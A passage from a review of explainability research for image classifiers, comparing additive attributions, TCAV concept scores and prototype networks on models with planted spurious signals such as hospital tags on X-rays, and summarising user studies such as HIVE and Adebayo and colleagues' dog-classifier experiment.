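A concept's contribution to such a sum can differ from the effect of removing that concept. Let w be (1, 0), let B be 2, and let the input be 3 for stripes and 4 for grass. The cosine is 0.6 and the response is 1.8, all of it from stripes, because the weight for grass is zero. Without grass, the cosine would be 1 and the response would be 3, so grass lowers the response by 1.2 by reducing the weight for stripes, even though its own contribution is zero.

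Parchami-Araghi and colleagues removed concepts one after another and measured how quickly the logit fell. It fell faster when they started with the largest contributions than when they ranked concepts by gradients or other common measures. At one earlier layer, removing only a few concepts sharply reduced accuracy because a small group contributed to every decision. Contributions still gave the best ranking when that group was left in place.

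The model's concept contributions also explain its mistakes in more detail than a single heat map does. When it misclassified a basketball photograph as volleyball, concepts such as the ball and the jerseys contributed to the logits for both sports, and only a few concepts contributed to just one.

FaCT explains its own predictions, so it can't directly explain a different network already in service. On ImageNet it was up to 3 percentage points less accurate than the B-cos network it was built from. Its concepts also come without names, so although each concept's contribution to the logit is exact, what the concept represents is still a matter of interpretation. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic labelling method, the concept they had described as limbs got the label "flexible", and one they had described as a person with a shirt got "rugby".

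## Experiments that compare the metrics on models with known behaviour

Anyone can check an explanation of the three-activation zebra model against the model's formula. For a real network, researchers usually have to create a known behaviour to check against. They plant a signal in the training data, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and see whether an explanation reveals this. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that judging an explanation by eye shows only whether it is plausible. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, so high test accuracy doesn't show that a model ignores them.

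No published study seems to have computed additive attributions, TCAV scores and prototype similarities for the same models and checked all three against known behaviour. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. It tested Integrated Gradients, TCAV and influence functions, but influence is not the same as prototype similarity. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and use image classifiers that are now old. Newer studies mostly test one kind of explanation at a time.

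### Captions that may not match the picture

Kim and colleagues, who introduced TCAV, trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a one-word caption written at the bottom. For one network, the caption always matched the picture. For the others, a random word such as "rabbit" had a set chance, up to 100 per cent, of replacing the correct caption. A network could therefore learn to use the picture, the caption or both.

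Four networks, trained with different shares of random captions, were tested on photographs without captions to find out whether they relied on the picture or the caption. A network that relied on the caption should lose accuracy. By this test, all four networks recognised cabs mainly from the picture. For cucumbers, the networks trained with less reliable captions relied more on the picture. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. The "image" concept scored high for cabs in every network, and its score for cucumbers rose with the share of random captions.

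Accuracy without captions is only an approximate ground truth. A network may learn both signals well enough to predict correctly from either one, so it would stay accurate without captions even if the caption had the larger effect when present.

Kim and colleagues also asked 50 people to judge the networks trained with no random captions and with only random captions. Each person looked at saliency maps for one network, made with Integrated Gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the photograph. They then rated on a ten-point scale how important the picture was to the network, and did the same for the caption. Their ratings correctly identified the more important one 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The two kinds of map never both led people to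 the right answer.

The experiment compares a calculated TCAV score with people's impressions of saliency maps. Participants weren't asked the same question about TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people understand those scores better than saliency maps. The analyst had also specified which two concepts TCAV would compare. A fairer test of Integrated Gradients would add up the attributions inside the caption area and compare the total with that for the rest of the photograph.

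### A hospital tag on an X-ray

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what the spurious signal is. Their main example is a network that sorts hand X-rays into five age groups. They added one of three signals to the training images of a single group, such as pre-puberty. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

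To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they calculated a *spurious score*. They took images without the signal that the network did not assign to the pre-puberty group, added the signal, and measured the fraction that the network then assigned to that group. They called a model spurious if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for all three signals and all classes were below 0.1.

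They then compared explanations in three ways:

- *Known spurious signal detection* (K-SSD) compares the spurious model's explanation of a tagged X-ray with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- The *cause-for-concern measure* (CCM) compares the two models' explanations of an ordinary X-ray. A high value is bad, because the spurious model then looks normal to anyone without a tagged X-ray.
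- The *false alarm measure* (FAM) compares the two models' explanations of a tagged X-ray. A high value is bad, because the normal model then seems to use the tag. A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one that highlights only the tag.

All of these use an index of visual similarity for attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hand X-rays.

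| Signal | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | K-SSD | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag | CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag | FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag | FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur | K-SSD | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur | CCM | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur | FAM | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

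Integrated Gradients is the only additive method of the four, so the study says little about additive attributions in general and nothing about SHAP.

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the model didn't. With Integrated Gradients, the similarity to the ideal map was 0.67 for the spurious model and 0.46 for the normal one. On the dog photographs, they were 0.79 and 0.77, so the map hardly distinguished a model that used the tag from one that didn't. None of the methods detected the blur reliably.

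Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a user who has no tagged X-rays to look at gets no warning from the maps. For three of the methods, the CCM values were low, so the two models' maps differed even on ordinary X-rays. But a user normally has only one model, so she can't make this comparison. She would also need to know how much the maps of two normal models differ to tell whether such a difference is a warning sign.

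### TCAV and influence functions on the same task

For TCAV, the concepts were the planted signals and six regions of the hand that a radiologist examines to judge age. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for each signal by name, the TCAV scores revealed the model's reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. Adebayo and colleagues also concluded that TCAV is less likely than attribution maps to wrongly indicate that a normal model relies on the signal.

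The scores for the six hand regions alone showed no significant difference between spurious and normal models. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but it gives an analyst no reason to suspect a tag she hasn't thought of. The same study also considered ACE, which finds concepts by cutting images into segments. The segmentation isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

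Adebayo and colleagues also ranked the training images by influence. For an X-ray with the planted signal, more of the top-ranked images also had that signal if the model was spurious. This held for the blur too. But a user sees the pattern only if she starts with an X-ray that has the signal. The spurious models also scored higher on a measure based on Hanawa and colleagues' identical class test, so a user who took a high score as a sign of quality would have trusted the wrong model. This is unsurprising because every training image with the signal belonged to one class.

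The influence results are also less direct than the others, because Adebayo and colleagues calculated influence for a simpler model trained to imitate the network. The simpler model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

An analyst who suspects that a model relies on a tag may not need an explanation method. She can paste the tag onto other X-rays and count how many predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues calculated the spurious score. TCAV has a clearer advantage for concepts that are hard to add to an image, but its results for those concepts are also harder to check.

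### Two hundred people judge a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They showed a dog-breed model to 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, and asked how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants learned in advance that there might be spurious signals. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

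| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who saw TCAV scores and knew about possible spurious signals rejected the spurious model, giving it a median rating of 2, compared with 4 in the control group. Participants who had not been told about spurious signals gave it a median of 3 whichever explanation they saw, which is lower than the control group's rating but not a rejection. With influence functions, the median was 3 for both models, so the lower rating for the spurious model may reflect general caution.

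Among participants who had not been told about the spurious signal, the median rating was 4 for the normal model and 3 for the spurious one with both SmoothGrad and TCAV, so these methods may have helped a little. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, and participants were not choosing between the two models. The attribution group saw SmoothGrad, so the study doesn't show how well people would do with SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

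### Differences that a classifier can detect

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human user with a classifier that predicts from an explanation whether it came from a spurious model. The classifier's accuracy is the *Explainer Divergence Score*, and 50 per cent means that the explanations gave it no useful information.

For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models to recognise simple shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on those of the other 30. The table gives its accuracy for three kinds of explanation on two sets of computer-generated images.

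| Images and signal | Integrated Gradients | Influential examples | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

On 3dshapes, the classifier could identify a spurious model from its Integrated Gradients maps with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. A person would see nothing unusual in these maps. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain a lot of information that people can't see about spurious signals.

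An analyst couldn't use this to find an unknown signal. The classifier was trained on 70 models with the signal it was meant to detect, and someone has to suspect the signal before they can build that training set. The result does help interpret the low CCM values that Adebayo and colleagues reported, since it suggests that a spurious model's maps can differ systematically from a normal model's.

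Cardozo and colleagues also object that the values of the earlier measures can't be compared between kinds of explanation. In one test, heatmaps of pure noise had a K-SSD of 0.965, almost as high as the 1.000 for ideal heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues had reported that two images of random noise have a similarity close to zero, so the two groups probably scaled or processed their maps differently. A value of 0.65 in one study therefore can't be compared with 0.65 in the other.

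The concept method in this experiment was Concept Model Extraction, which uses a model's activations to predict which concepts are present. It does not measure whether those concepts affect the logit, so its low scores are not evidence against TCAV.

### Looking for a signal nobody has named

A prototype network displays its stored examples whether or not anyone suspects a problem, so it might reveal a planted signal that TCAV would miss. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* describes a ProtoPNet trained on bird photographs with patches added as a spurious signal. Of its 1,509 prototypes, 27 clearly showed the patches, both in their highlighted boxes and in their three closest training examples. The researchers knew what to look for, but someone who didn't would have to examine about 56 prototypes on average to find each one. They had also chosen a model with a large gap between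 training and validation accuracy, because this suggested that it relied on the patches. A signal spread over the whole photograph, such as the compression artefacts that Hoffmann and colleagues studied, would not show up as a separate patch.

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) showed participants visual concepts from PIP-Net, or named concepts from a second model, and asked them to mark those that seemed irrelevant to the task. The instructions warned them about shortcuts and gave the example of a wolf classifier that detects snow. The participants were therefore more like those Adebayo and colleagues had told about spurious signals than like users with no reason to suspect a fault.

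Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, try to find signals without having to name them in advance. They isolate the parts of a recording that explain a classifier's decisions, use several audio-language models to describe those parts, and use a language model to extract the concepts that recur. A person then checks the list for anything that should not affect the classifier's decisions. They evaluate the method on sound collections in which they control whether a spurious correlation is present. The method combines attribution and concepts. It can miss a signal if the attribution picks the wrong part of the recording or if the audio-language models can't describe the sound.

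### What people can predict from examples and concepts

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test people instead of planting signals. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants saw a picture of one prototype and a new image with four marked regions, and chose the region in which the model found that prototype. They were right 69 per cent of the time with DisParQ, 60 per cent with PIP-Net and 52 per cent with CFM, while guessing would give 25 per cent or less. The correct answer came from the model, so the test measures how well people can predict where the model finds a prototype. But a region can be easy to predict even if it doesn't matter to the class logit.

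*ConEx* (2026) gave 58 participants an image with one concept highlighted and asked which of five concept explanations matched it. It also measured whether different people described a concept in similar words. Both tests measure whether people can understand the concepts, not whether the explanations are faithful to the model.

In *ProDG* (2026), participants chose which of two prototype explanations fitted an image, and they did significantly better than chance on ImageNet. The alternative explanation came from randomly selected classes, so the task was easier than telling apart two classes the model might confuse.

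*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested prototypes of situations in a driving game by comparing two groups of 25 people, one with prototypes and one without explanations. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the driving program would fail but did not make them more confident overall. This is encouraging because the usual worry is that explanations raise confidence without improving judgement. Because the second group had no explanations, the study doesn't show whether prototypes work better than attributions or concepts.

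*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) collected people's opinions of explanations for loan decisions. Eleven participants said examples were easy to understand and let them compare applications quickly, and eight found feature-based explanations helpful. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, such opinions can't show whether an explanation is faithful.

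Researchers can also test explanations on language models acting as users. *ConSim* (2025) does this for concept explanations because using language models allows far larger experiments. It presents the results as an approximation that does not replace studies with people. The language models it used, such as GPT-4o-mini, are much weaker than current ones.

### Prototypes and heatmaps in HIVE

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet, with two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, in 19 online studies with 950 participants. (The first author is not the Kim who introduced TCAV.) GradCAM makes a heatmap from the gradients and activations of a late layer. BagNet scores small regions of an image and adds the scores to get the class score, so its heatmap is additive by design.

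In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes, without the class names, and tried to choose the correct class. The table gives the results for bird photographs. The last row covers only photographs that the model classified correctly.

| | GradCAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
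|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that participants believed | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions that participants believed | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Participants chose the correct class out of four | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. GradCAM was the most useful for choosing among four classes when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the share of participants who chose the correct class fell to 26.4 per cent, about the same as guessing.

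BagNet shows that an additive explanation can be exact and still hard to read. The network always predicts the class whose heatmap has the highest sum, so participants could identify its prediction by finding the strongest of four heatmaps. They did so 50.4 per cent of the time when the prediction was correct and 30.0 per cent of the time when it was wrong.

Participants also rated how similar the prototype matches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and neither was significant. Their p-values correspond to only about ten data points, so the negative signs are weak evidence of a negative relationship. The results support Hoffmann and colleagues' warning that two patches can score high without looking alike, but they don't show precisely how far the model's scores differ from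 people's ratings.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE's researchers asked participants for finer ratings than people can give reliably and hid the activation values from them. It also objects that participants saw the prototypes one class at a time, which is not how many of these networks classify an image. The researchers had to simplify the explanations because full ones would have overwhelmed people. For instance, ProtoTree makes up to ten decisions per image, and participants made only the last two. The results therefore show how people handle shortened explanations, and part of their difficulty may come from what the researchers left out.

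HIVE tested only explanations of single predictions, so it did not include TCAV. Its participants knew nothing about the models' reasons. The ground truth was whether each prediction was correct, so HIVE measures how useful the explanations are for catching errors, not how faithful they are.

### Heatmaps and nearest neighbours

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked people to decide whether a ResNet-34's label for a photograph was correct. All 320 lay participants saw the label and the model's confidence. Most also saw either a heatmap or the photograph's three nearest neighbours among the training images of the predicted class. One of the heatmaps came from a separate program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture, so it did not depend on the classifier.

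| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the neighbours helped people significantly more than GradCAM did. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with neighbours than with no explanation, perhaps because most people can't tell similar breeds apart. Both results come from a deliberately difficult mix of images in which two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because of adversarial noise. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs, people with neighbours did best on dogs too, scoring 82.9 per cent. Accepting or rejecting labels automatically by the classifier's confidence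 in them scored 81.1 per cent.

In a small study, machine-learning researchers also did better with the neighbours. The six who saw neighbours were right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for the five who saw GradCAM.

The differences between the heatmaps on ImageNet were not significant, so a heatmap unrelated to the classifier helped people about as much as GradCAM did. Better decisions therefore don't show that people have learned anything about the model. The same may be true of the neighbours, because similar photographs can help someone recognise a lorikeet whatever the classifier does. Explanations can also mislead people, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment in which uninformative ones made people worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than having no explanation.

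GradCAM did better than prototypes in HIVE, where people had to choose among four unnamed bird species, but worse than nearest neighbours in Nguyen and colleagues' study, where people had to check a named ImageNet label. The two studies therefore don't show whether examples are better than heatmaps in general. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't test the usual additive attributions in their main study. They tried Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot but dropped both because the maps were too noisy to be useful.

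### Heatmaps, concepts and prototypes for the same people

In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people all three forms of explanation for bird photographs: heatmaps, bar charts of concepts, and prototypes. Participants had to say which parts of the bird were most and least important to the model. Sixteen found the static concept charts confusing.

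The study also tested interactive versions, including one in which people could make changes, such as turning a wing from red to blue, and see how the explanation and prediction changed. Half of the participants found this overwhelming because several things could change at once, but six used it to correct their reading of a concept chart. Most people changed one part at a time and changed it back before trying another.

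Panigrahi and colleagues made mock-ups of the explanations so that they could control what each participant saw. They did not generate the bars and heatmaps with TCAV or an attribution method, and they had no model whose behaviour they could check the explanations against. Their statistical tests compared the static and interactive versions, so the study does not rank heatmaps, concepts and prototypes.
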